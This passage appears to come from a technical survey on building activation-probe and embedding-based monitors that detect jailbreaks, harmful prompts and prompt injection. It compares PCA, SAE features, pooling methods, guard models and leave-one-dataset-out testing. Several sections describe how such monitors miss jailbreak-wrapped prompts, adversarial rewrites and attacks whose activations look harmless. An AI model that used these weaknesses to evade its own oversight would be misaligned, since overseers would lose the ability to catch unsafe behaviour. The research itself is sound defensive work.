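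*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) gives the clearest figures for different numbers of dimensions. It tests a monitor for streams of prompts, measuring how often the monitor raises an alarm when a stream switches to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) from a source absent from the monitor's training data. It counts an alarm as false when the stream switches between two known sources.

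| PCA dimensions | Switches to an unseen source detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.3% | 2.9% |
| 16 | 41.7% | 4.0% |
| 32 | 46.7% | 3.5% |
| 64 | 46.5% | 3.6% |

Detection rises up to 32 dimensions and then levels off. A few components may be enough to detect familiar attacks, while unfamiliar attacks may differ in directions of lower variance. But the 95% intervals overlap (25% to 52% at 8 dimensions and 35% to 62% at 32), so the evidence for a difference between the two settings is weak.

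Retaining a fixed share of the variance can require more components than these studies kept. *Detection Without Correction* needed between 97 and 184 components to retain 95%. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, 42 components of a 4,096-number activation held 64% of the variance and 119 held 95%. These counts depend partly on sample size, since n outputs have at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance.

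Reduction seems to matter more for detectors that rely on distances. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) compares each new input with known safe and malicious ones, using either nearest neighbours or estimated class covariances. Both become unreliable with 4,096 dimensions and limited data. The study trains a small neural network to reduce the activations to 256 numbers, using labels to push safe and malicious inputs apart, and reports better detection than with PCA or no reduction. The labels probably explain part of the improvement over PCA, which does not look for directions that separate the two groups. *SALLIE* (2026), which also uses nearest neighbours, tunes the number of components and includes the unreduced activations as an option. Tuning the amount of reduction in this way is a sensible default for probes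 too.

Even one principal component can be enough to detect harmful prompts on some test sets. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, computed the first principal component of the activations for 200 safe prompts and scored new prompts by whether their angle to it was unusually large or unusually small. On six variants of two small models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, this score separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC between 0.937 and 0.964. Using two, three or four components did worse at every layer. Harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one model family and smaller angles in the other, so a rule that flagged only large angles would have failed on half of the variants.

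These AUCs overstate how well the monitors would work in use. The precision that Llorente-Saguer reports implies that, to catch 90% of harmful prompts, the best variant would flag about 7% of ordinary prompts and the worst about 13%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports the same problem with a 9-billion-parameter classifier, which had an AUC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful cases at a false positive rate of 1%. A builder who checks only that PCA leaves the AUC unchanged could miss a large drop in detection at a strict threshold.

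*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* also found that a single direction could detect harmful intent in each of 12 models, and that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit it. But the direction depended on whether the tokens were summarised by taking the last one or the maximum over all of them. These two methods gave nearly perpendicular directions at the same layer, and removing the last-token direction left the other almost intact. So one direction can be enough for detection without containing all the information about harm.

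A text embedding is a vector that a separate model computes to represent a whole text, and how far a builder can shorten it depends on that model. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) kept only the first 128 numbers of each vector, which is strictly feature selection. Performance fell by about 0.8 points for gte-Qwen2, an embedding model built on a language model, and by about 13 points for E5-large, even though this kept 12.5% of E5-large's vector and only 3.6% of gte-Qwen2's. The tests used general text tasks, not safety classification.

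### Reduction as a defence against evasion

Some researchers have proposed dimensionality reduction as a protection against inputs altered to fool a classifier. If a linear classifier gives an output a score that exceeds the threshold by s, the smallest change to the output's features that brings the score down to the threshold has length s/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a classifier needs a large weight to make use of a low-variance component, and large weights let small changes have large effects. Removing those components should therefore make small changes much less effective while losing little information.

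In the two-feature example, the average unsafe output lies 0.74 units from the threshold of the classifier that uses both features, and 0.86 units from the threshold of the classifier that uses only the first principal component. Reduction therefore makes the average unsafe output harder to disguise, but it also raises the error from 1.1% to 26%. Dropping X₂ does better than using the first principal component on both measures, with a distance of 1.00 and an error of 15.9%.

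Early experiments suggested a much more favourable trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In 2017, Bhagoji and colleagues tested PCA as a defence on handwritten digits and smartphone motion data. Attackers who knew about the defence had to make changes up to five times as large as without it, while accuracy on unaltered inputs usually fell by only 0.5 to 2 percentage points. They acknowledged that the defence reduced successful attacks but did not eliminate them.

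Later that year, Carlini and Wagner repeated the digit experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), using 26 versions of the classifier with between 9 and 784 dimensions. The version with 25 components was nearly three times as hard to fool as the one with all 784, which confirmed the earlier pattern. But it was easier to fool than almost any undefended convolutional network, a type of network designed for images. The convolutional network was also more accurate. Adding PCA to a convolutional network and changing nothing else gave no extra protection, so the apparent benefit had depended on starting from a weak classifier.

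Carlini and Wagner also examined the opposite approach: keeping the low-variance components and treating unusual values in them as a sign of tampering. This worked on the digits only when the attacker did not try to avoid detection, and that success depended on the borders of those images being nearly always blank. On colour photographs, they found no detectable difference between altered and natural images.

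*Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) also states that PCA does not protect image classifiers from an attacker who knows the whole system, and adds that heavy reduction removes information these classifiers need. It argues that reduction suits detectors that learn only what normal inputs look like, and reports that its own method of this kind is highly robust. Llorente-Saguer's monitor is also trained only on normal inputs, but the image results don't show that a text monitor would gain the same protection.

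In 2025, Teo and colleagues applied reduction inside the language model itself. They inserted random projections into its attention layers to defend against people who disable its refusals by editing its activations. They report that reducing dimensions made such attacks much less successful. However, the model with random projections performed well only on data similar to its retraining data, and failed on many prompts from other datasets, including mathematics problems. They suggest that the projections may have compressed the model's knowledge too far, and propose a second design that uses a single trained bottleneck instead.

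Someone trying to get text past a monitor usually can't edit activations directly, and the size of a change to a feature vector is a poor guide to how hard it would be to produce by rewriting the text. PCA limits which directions the probe uses, but a rewrite might still shift activations along any remaining direction that separates safe from unsafe outputs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* acknowledges that adversarial inputs it did not test can evade activation probes, so its success with a single direction is not evidence that using fewer directions makes a monitor safer.

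## Words, activations and sparse features as inputs

The choice of starting vector often affects the monitor more than later shortening that vector with PCA or random projection. The main candidates are word counts, text embeddings, raw activations, SAE features and the score of a guard model, which is a language model that judges whether a text is unsafe.

| Input | What it captures | Extra computation | Who can obtain it |
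|---|---|---|---|
| Word and character counts | Which words or spellings occur | Counting | Anyone with the text |
| Text embedding | General meaning, as far as the embedding model preserves it | One pass through the embedding model | Anyone with the text |
| Guard model's score | A judgement of the whole text | One pass through the guard model | Anyone with the text and a guard model |
| Raw activations | What the monitored model computes as it reads and writes | Almost none | Whoever runs the monitored model |
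| SAE features | Part of the same information, in units that may have a recognisable meaning | An SAE encoder for each layer used | Whoever runs the model and has an SAE for it |

### Inputs that need only the text

Word counts work on text from any model, and a reviewer can see which words caused a flag. Counts of short character sequences handle unusual spellings better. "Bleach" and "bleaching" share the sequences "ble", "lea", "eac" and "ach", so a classifier that has learned from one partly recognises the other, whereas word counts treat them as unrelated features. Neither kind of count records how distant words relate to each other.

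TF-IDF, a common refinement of word counts, gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it as a baseline for detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. Classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did better.

Word counts are also useful for checking training data. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, the conversations relied too heavily on particular words. They changed the prompts to get more variety, then used a word-count classifier to find and remove conversations dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" or "trivial". A probe trained on the original conversations could have scored well just by detecting those words.

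A text embedding comes from a model that processes words in context, so it can in principle distinguish a warning from an instruction that uses the same words. But embedding models usually learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, and a warning about the toxic gas bleach can produce is similar in most respects to a recipe for making that gas. How well an embedding separates the two depends on how the model was trained.

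McKenzie and colleagues used two methods to score conversations with a guard model. In the first, they gave the guard a conversation and two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes. The score was the probability of the high-stakes continuation relative to the low-stakes one. In the second, they replaced the guard's final layer, which predicts words, with a linear classifier and trained the whole model on labelled examples. Both methods turn the whole conversation into one feature. With a prompted guard, the builder can change the definition of "unsafe" by editing the prompt.

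This one feature is expensive. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes take about a millionth of the computation of guards with similar performance.

On six test datasets, the probes' average AUC was about the same as that of fine-tuned guards with 8 to 12 billion parameters and higher than that of guards with 1 billion. Prompted guards with 27 and 70 billion parameters did best. At a false positive rate of 1%, a prompted guard with 8 billion parameters caught more high-stakes cases than the probes, despite its lower AUC. All these results may be optimistic, because GPT-4o labelled the test conversations and McKenzie and colleagues discarded the ambiguous ones.

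The probes in this comparison had been trained only on synthetic conversations. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation they would monitor was enough to improve them, and with more examples they had a higher AUC than the best prompted guard.

A guard and a probe can also complement each other. McKenzie and colleagues took the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, sent them to a guard, and averaged the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this could do better than either monitor alone. It even helped when the guard was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that did worse than the probe, so the two monitors must make partly different mistakes.

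### Access to activations

Only the company that runs a closed model can read its activations. Someone who has only the text can run it through an open model and train a probe on that model's activations, but this takes a full pass through the open model and captures only what that model computes about the text.

A test by Gallifant and colleagues suggests that a substitute model can sometimes be good enough. They tried to predict whether an instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would answer factual questions correctly. SAE features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model predicted this almost as well as the larger model's own features, and sometimes better. The two models belong to the same family, so a less closely related substitute may do worse.

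SAE features are harder to obtain than activations because someone must first train an SAE for each model and layer. Gallifant and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because it was the only family with public SAEs for models of several sizes at comparable layers.

### Choosing a layer

Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per layer for each token, so a reply of 500 tokens has about 75 million activation values. A probe that reads only layer 20 at the last token uses one in 21,000 of them. Choosing a layer and token is a form of feature selection, though builders seldom describe it that way, and it discards far more values than a later filter or L1 penalty is likely to.

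Layers near the middle usually work best. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that probes on Gemma-2-9B did best at layer 20, and McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in their larger model. Gallifant and colleagues compared an early, a middle and a late layer in each of three models and found that the middle one was typically better, but only slightly. They suggest that middle layers balance information about grammar with information about meaning.

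The best single layer may lack useful information found in other layers, as Cunningham and colleagues' weaker results with fewer layers suggest. Cross-validation over single layers can't reveal this loss because it never tests layers in combination.

### Combining tokens

A linear probe can compute a score at every token, but a monitor usually needs one score for the whole text. This can be the last token's score, or the mean or maximum of the scores across all tokens. It can also be the highest average score in a short moving window, which is called the maximum of rolling means.

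This example uses three replies and a threshold of 0. The first is a safe reply of 100 tokens, where one alarming word scores 4 and every other token scores −1. The second has 1,000 tokens, including a dangerous passage of 20 tokens that score 4 each, and the rest score −1 each. The third is unsafe throughout, and each of its 100 tokens scores 1. The alarming word and the dangerous passage both come before the last token.

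| Reply | Last token | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of 20-token means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, one alarming word | −1 | −0.95 | 4 | −0.75 |
| Unsafe passage in a long reply | −1 | −0.90 | 4 | 4 |
| Unsafe throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last token and the mean miss the unsafe passage, and the maximum flags the safe reply. Only the rolling mean classifies all three correctly, because the dangerous passage in the example is exactly as long as the window.

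Other methods did better on real data. McKenzie and colleagues found that a rolling mean over 40 tokens did less well overall than the plain mean, and that the last-token probe was consistently poor. The maximum was competitive only on a dataset of medical dialogues, where the stakes may depend on specific words. The researchers suggest that the stakes in most conversations depend on context spread over all the tokens.

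Two weighted averages did about as well as the mean or slightly better. A softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. An attention probe learns the weights separately, using one vector q to decide how much each token counts and another vector v to score it:

score = Σ aₜ (v·xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σ exp(q·xᵤ).

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. If q is zero, every token has the same weight and the result is the plain mean. If q picks out dangerous passages, the harmless text in a long reply no longer dilutes them. The attention probe had the best average AUC on the development data, above 0.95, while the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the test data. Both needed a minimum amount of training data to do well, and the plain mean was best on small training sets.

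Exponential smoothing also reduces the effect of isolated words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) multiplies each new token's score by 0.1, adds 0.9 times the previous smoothed score, and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. In the example above, the single alarming word would raise the smoothed score only from −1 to −0.5, while the dangerous passage would raise it to 3.4. Smoothing helps less when alarming words recur throughout a harmless text. In one of the paper's examples, most of the probes it compared wrongly flagged a discussion of strategy in a game as showing harmful intent.

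Probes that read only the last token of the prompt can do very well on standard tests and still miss jailbreaks. In *Before the Last Token* (2026), such probes caught 96% to 100% of direct harmful requests from two benchmarks across three models. They caught nearly as many in a third set of requests, but missed a substantial share of that set after the researchers wrapped the requests in jailbreak templates. Lowering the threshold would have caught more of them, but it would also have flagged more harmless requests on sensitive topics.

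Another limitation of a probe on the prompt is that it runs before the model has written anything, so at best it can predict that the reply will be unsafe. To observe the reply, a monitor has to read activations while the model writes, as Cunningham and colleagues' probe does.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a probe on the first few tokens of the reply and reported that it stopped attacks that prompt-time methods missed. Mitra later noted that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, but that a theoretical argument in it still stands. The argument is that if a monitor intervenes only when an activation at one layer looks different from those of harmless text, it can't detect an attack whose activation looks harmless at that layer, however many tokens it checks. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't show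 how common such attacks are or whether a probe on the reply would catch them.

### Adding an instruction before reading

A builder can also change the activation before reading it by adding text for the model to process. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, append a short instruction to the user's message, such as a request to say whether the input is malicious or benign. They read the activation at the instruction's last token, then delete the instruction from the model's working memory so that it doesn't affect the reply. The model has to process about 29 extra tokens. According to the paper, Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that such instructions helped in GPT-4o, but didn't establish which part of the instruction was responsible.

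David and Fomin compared several appended texts on three open models and 13 datasets, always testing the probe on a dataset it was not trained on. The table gives the average change in AUC, in percentage points, relative to appending nothing.

| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
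| Classify the message by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the message as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify the message as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a class "A" or "B" without explaining the letters helped about as much as naming the real classes. David and Fomin conclude that the request to classify matters more for AUC than the criterion does. The criterion still has some effect, since asking about length made the probe worse on Llama. Naming the real classes also improved detection at a 1% false positive rate, although David and Fomin caution that this measurement is noisy.

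The averages combine very different results across datasets. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUC from about 80 to 90 on one dataset and from 81 to 91 on another, but it made little difference where the AUC was already near 100. The instruction to read carefully lowered the AUC from 83 to 63 on one dataset but raised it on two others.

Appending an instruction also helped probes that combine many tokens, raising the AUC in 110 of 120 combinations of model, pooling method and instruction. The best instruction varied with the pooling method, so builders have to choose the two together. The experiments covered only users' messages, and the effect could be different for probes applied to replies.

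### Do SAE features help?

An SAE computes its features from an activation, so they can't contain more information about the label than the activation does. They may contain less, because the SAE reconstructs the activation only approximately. But a monitor trained on the features could still perform better if a simple classifier can use the information more easily in this form, or if training on a few meaningful features reduces overfitting.

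An ordinary SAE may not have a feature for the property that the monitor needs. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training one unit of an SAE to predict the label while the SAE as a whole learns to reconstruct activations. A decision tree on this SAE needed up to 98% fewer nodes than a tree on an ordinary SAE to reach the same accuracy. But that unit is very similar to a linear probe, because it computes a weighted sum of the activation and learns from labels. The comparison was with an ordinary SAE, so it doesn't show an advantage over training a probe directly.

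The two main studies from 2025 made that comparison for ordinary SAEs and reached different conclusions. Gallifant and colleagues report that SAE features did better than both raw activations and TF-IDF. SAE features had an F-measure of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations, when they varied the amount of training data for toxicity detection in several languages.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on sparse autoencoder features, across 113 yes-no tasks. For each task, they first chose among five kinds of classifier on raw activations by AUC on validation data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they selected one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC on test data fell slightly.

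SAE probes brought no improvement on average with as few as two training examples, with one class making up only 5% of the data, or with up to half of the training labels wrong. They also often did worse than raw activations when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. Meaningful features might be expected to help more in all of these conditions.

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues, main test |
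|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxicity | 113 varied tasks |
| Tokens used for SAE features | All, added together | Last only |
| Tokens used for raw activations | Last only | Last only |
| SAE features kept | All, as yes-no values | The 16 or 128 with the largest difference between class averages |
| Measure | F-measure | AUC |

The clearest problem with Gallifant and colleagues' comparison is that the two classifiers used different tokens. The SAE classifier could use evidence from anywhere in the text, while the classifier on raw activations used only the last token, which McKenzie and colleagues found to be a poor choice. So the SAE classifier might have performed better because of the extra tokens, not the SAE.

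Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on some of their own tasks. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes beat raw-activation probes on 2.2% of tasks. Letting the SAE probes take each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%. When the raw-activation probes could also combine tokens, using attention, the share fell by more than half, to 8.7%.

A suitable baseline also has to combine tokens in a way that makes sense for raw activations. The maximum of an SAE feature over all tokens shows how strongly the feature fired anywhere in the text. A single number in a raw activation usually has no such meaning, and taking each number's maximum separately mixes values from different tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking maximums of raw activations this way worked poorly. They point out that Bricken and colleagues used this method as the baseline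 in a 2024 comparison that slightly favoured SAE features.

Unequal access to tokens probably isn't the whole explanation, because SAE probes with all tokens still lost to last-token probes on about four-fifths of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Converting SAE features to yes-no values doesn't seem to explain the rest, since they tried it and saw no significant benefit. Keeping more features may explain it, since they also found that SAE probes improved as the number of features grew, and Gallifant and colleagues kept all of them.

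Gallifant and colleagues' results are mixed on whether to use all SAE features or only some. Using all of them gave the best peak results in toxicity detection across languages. Keeping only the 10 to 50 features with the largest difference between class averages gave better average results, with less variation, over all settings, including training on one language and testing on another.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Toxic language can appear anywhere in a text, so adding up features over all tokens works well for finding it. Many of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks instead require judging how two parts of a text relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The measures also differ, since the F-measure, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. A decisive test would compare SAE features with attention probes on the safety tasks that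 Gallifant and colleagues used.

On the current evidence, raw activations are the best starting point for building the most accurate monitor. SAE features are more useful for understanding what a classifier has learned, but their automatically generated descriptions can mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". They also used an SAE feature to discover that many labels in a grammar dataset were wrong, then found that an ordinary probe on raw activations would have revealed the same errors.

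### Four features out of two million

GateWatch, the monitor by Spanioli and David, uses SAE features to produce a rule short enough to read in full. It builds the rule in five steps:

1. Run each labelled text through Gemma-2-9B and an SAE for each of its 42 layers. At every token, give each SAE feature a firing bit, which is 1 if the feature's value exceeds a threshold supplied with the SAE and 0 otherwise.
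2. Turn each feature's firing bits into three yes-no values: whether it fired at the last token, whether it fired at any token, and whether it fired at least twice. With 16,384 features per layer, this gives about 2.1 million values.
3. Rank these values by the difference in how often they are "yes" in the two classes, and keep the top K.
4. Build rules from the K values with at most five logic gates, such as AND, OR and exclusive-or.
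5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for different K, and choose the rule with the highest accuracy on validation data.

Step 4 can be done by searching directly for short formulas, by simplifying a trained linear classifier until it fits the limit, or by training a small network of gates. In a task that sorts support requests into computer problems and personnel matters, the third method produced a rule with a single OR gate, which fires if either of two features is present. One of these features is described as "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms". The rule was right 72.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for a probe with access to all the SAE features at layer 20.

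Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. The next table gives average accuracy for several sets of inputs. The formula search produced all the five-gate rules in the table.

| Classifier | Layers and tokens | Features used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 3,584 | 83.76% |
| SAE probe | Layer 20, last token | 265 on average, from 16,384 | 81.66% |
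| Linear classifier on firing bits | Layer 20, last token | Up to 256 | 79.17% |
| Five-gate rule | Layer 20, last token | Up to 6 | 74.02% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, last token | Up to 6 | 78.54% |
| Five-gate rule | All layers, all tokens | 3.8 on average | 80.49% |

The last row suggests that discarding nearly all features lowers performance by only 1.17 percentage points compared with the SAE probe. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better, so there may be no loss. But the features for the rule in the last row could come from any layer or token, while those for the SAE probe came from one layer and one token.

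With the same layer and token as the SAE probe, the five-gate rule is 7.64 points worse than the probe. Switching from SAE values to a linear classifier on firing bits loses about 2.5 of those points, and reducing that classifier to a five-gate rule loses the other 5.2. Giving the rule access to the other layers recovers 4.5 points, and adding the other tokens recovers another 2.0.

A few features can be enough if the builder selects them from a wide enough range. Restricting the monitor to one layer and one token before selection removed features that a five-gate rule needed. GateWatch selected features from 40 of the 42 layers. Layers 15 to 26 supplied 64% of them, but layer 20 supplied only 2.7%, close to an equal share per layer. A builder who chooses the best single layer for a full probe may therefore miss the best individual features for a short rule.

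These results don't show how much accuracy GateWatch loses by discarding some of the available features. Measuring that would require a larger classifier trained with access to all layers and tokens, which Spanioli and David did not include. They did train four standard classifiers on the same features used in the five-gate rules from the formula search. These classifiers reached 80.39% to 80.61% accuracy, almost the same as the rules' 80.49%. Any further gain would therefore have to come from different or additional features.

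When too few features are kept, examples from opposite classes can have identical inputs, and no classifier can tell them apart. In a task that asks whether a tweet expresses sadness, Spanioli and David measured how many examples shared all their selected values with an example of the opposite class. With 8 values, 95% did. With 128, only 0.2% did, but just 7% of test examples had a combination of values that also occurred in the training data. A classifier with 128 values must therefore generalise to combinations it has never seen, which is harder when training examples are scarce.

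Another limit is that the ranking in step 3 scores each value separately, so it may discard features that an exclusive-or gate in step 4 would need. Spanioli and David acknowledge this and leave joint feature selection to future work.

Selection on validation data is also imprecise here, because most tasks had 924 examples for ranking features and building rules but only 100 for choosing among the rules. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 examples has a standard error of 4 points, so the choice of K can easily depend on chance. Choosing K on the test set would have been worse. Spanioli and David did this in an earlier version of the analysis and reported an accuracy of 81.70% for the five-gate rules, which was 1.21 points too high.

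GateWatch did best when the label depended on which concepts appear in a text, as in spam or sentiment detection. On 13 such tasks, its five-gate rules were 2.6 points more accurate than the SAE probe on average. On 11 tasks that required relating parts of a text to one another, they were 5.6 points less accurate. A monitor may face both kinds of task. For example, a few features could show that a reply mentions bleach, ammonia and a warning, but not whether the warning applies to mixing them.

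Discarding features saves a lot of computation. Running the full SAE encoder for one layer takes about 59 million multiplications per token, while computing GateWatch's selected features takes about 14,000. With 1,000 GateWatch monitors running, the language model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. With 1,000 linear probes on raw activations, it kept 95% to 98%, depending on how many layers and tokens the probes read, so the saving is much smaller for a builder who doesn't otherwise need SAE features.

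A short rule also gives the builder less control over false alarms. A GateWatch rule outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and changing its false positive rate requires building a different rule. Spanioli and David chose rules by their accuracy on balanced data, which doesn't show whether any of them would work at a false positive rate of 1% or less.

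## Features that identify the dataset

Filters, wrappers and penalties all keep features that predict the label in the training data. In safety work, the unsafe and safe examples often come from different collections, so any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label. For example, the jailbreak dataset described in *SoK* (2025) combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources with about 1.1 million harmless prompts from 14 sources. A feature that predicts the label only because of how the data was assembled is called a shortcut feature.

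### Why selection methods choose shortcuts

Suppose a builder takes unsafe replies from a safety test and safe replies from customer service logs. Because of how the two systems save text, 95% of the safety-test replies end with a blank line, but 5% of the customer service replies do. If the classes are balanced, the blank line has 0.71 bits of mutual information with the label. The earlier feature, whether a reply names a chemical, had rates of 80% and 20% and 0.28 bits of mutual information.

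A filter would therefore rank the blank line first. Forward selection would also start with it, because its cross-validated error is 5%, compared with 20% for the chemical names. But if safe and unsafe replies in real traffic are equally likely to end with a blank line, a classifier that relies on it will do no better than chance. Even nested cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem, because every fold contains replies from the same two systems.

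Shortcuts can also make useful features look redundant, as the social security number did with the patients' symptoms. If each collection contains only one class, a method that removes redundant features could keep the features that identify the collection and drop the chemical names.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

To measure the effect on real data, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in e-mails or tool results. After Fomin merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, six datasets were all malicious, five were all harmless and six had both classes. A classifier that recognised only which dataset a prompt came from, and always gave that dataset's more common label, would be right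 on about 90% of these prompts.

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the builder trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin's main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, read at the end of the user's message. Its AUC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

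The AUC of 0.912 was computed from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained probes. Some of the drop may therefore come from differences in scale between the probes' scores. But some probes also ranked prompts badly within a single held-out dataset. On the mixed datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a direct comparison between new examples from a familiar dataset and examples from an unfamiliar one. The table gives accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, but its two columns use somewhat different samples.

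| Dataset | Dataset included in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless e-mails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Because all the Enron e-mails are harmless, the false positive rate on them rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. At the same threshold, the false positive rate on Dolly, a held-out dataset of ordinary instructions, was 0.4%. Jayavibhav has the largest drop in the table, 25.4 points, and contains both classes, so single-class datasets don't explain the whole gap.

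The held-out probes also did poorly at strict thresholds. The next table compares them with two guard models at the same false positive rates on harmless datasets.

| Monitor | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Hidden instructions caught | Password extraction caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
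| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |

Holding out one dataset can still be too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. The probe's accuracy on them was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time and 44.6% with both held out. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless, so the true gap may be larger than measured.

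All these probes classify prompts, not outputs, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a monitor. Replies written by one model may vary less in format than prompts written by many people and programs, and would then contain fewer markers. But a builder who collects unsafe replies from one model and safe replies from another would introduce new markers. The labels also record whether the prompt is an attack, and a model may answer an attack with a safe refusal.

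### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless dataset, a setup that makes shortcuts especially easy to find. Accuracy was above 98% on new examples from the same two datasets. On AdvBench, which was not in the training data, a Llama-3.1-70B probe trained on one malicious dataset detected 16.7% of the malicious prompts, and a probe trained on another detected 0.4%.

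A naive Bayes classifier using counts of words and short phrases also usually exceeded 95% accuracy on familiar datasets. High accuracy on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe uses anything beyond wording.

To separate wording from meaning, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts from two of the datasets, the share flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. The probes had evidently learned the phrasing of malicious prompts in their training data. They had also learned individual words, since they flagged 40–80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

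When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. So the models could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes could fit the training data with little need for that distinction. Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem.

### The retention score

Fomin's retention score measures how much a feature's weight depends on any one dataset. If w is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₋ᵢ is its weight after training without dataset i, the score is

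r = minᵢ (w₋ᵢ / w).

The next table works this out for three features and three datasets, where A contains password attacks, B contains e-mails and C contains jailbreaks.

| Feature | Full weight | Weight without A | Weight without B | Weight without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| E-mail header | −1.5 | −1.6 | −0.15 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Mention of a password | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

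The role-play feature keeps at least 80% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The e-mail header counts as a sign of safety almost entirely because of dataset B. Without dataset A, the password feature's weight changes sign. This gives a ratio of −0.2, and Fomin sets negative ratios to zero.

Fomin calculated the score for the 50 SAE features with the largest weights in a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B. At a threshold of 0.5, 14 counted as shortcuts. At least 11 of these depended on single-class datasets, including six on Mosscap. Every Mosscap prompt has the same system message about a secret password, so any feature that responds to that message identifies the dataset.

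A simpler check is the firing ratio, which is how often a feature fires on malicious prompts divided by how often it fires on harmless ones. A builder might suspect any feature with a ratio below 1.5. Six of the 14 shortcuts would pass this check, and 13 of the 36 stable features would fail it. One shortcut that passed kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin held out the Jayavibhav dataset.

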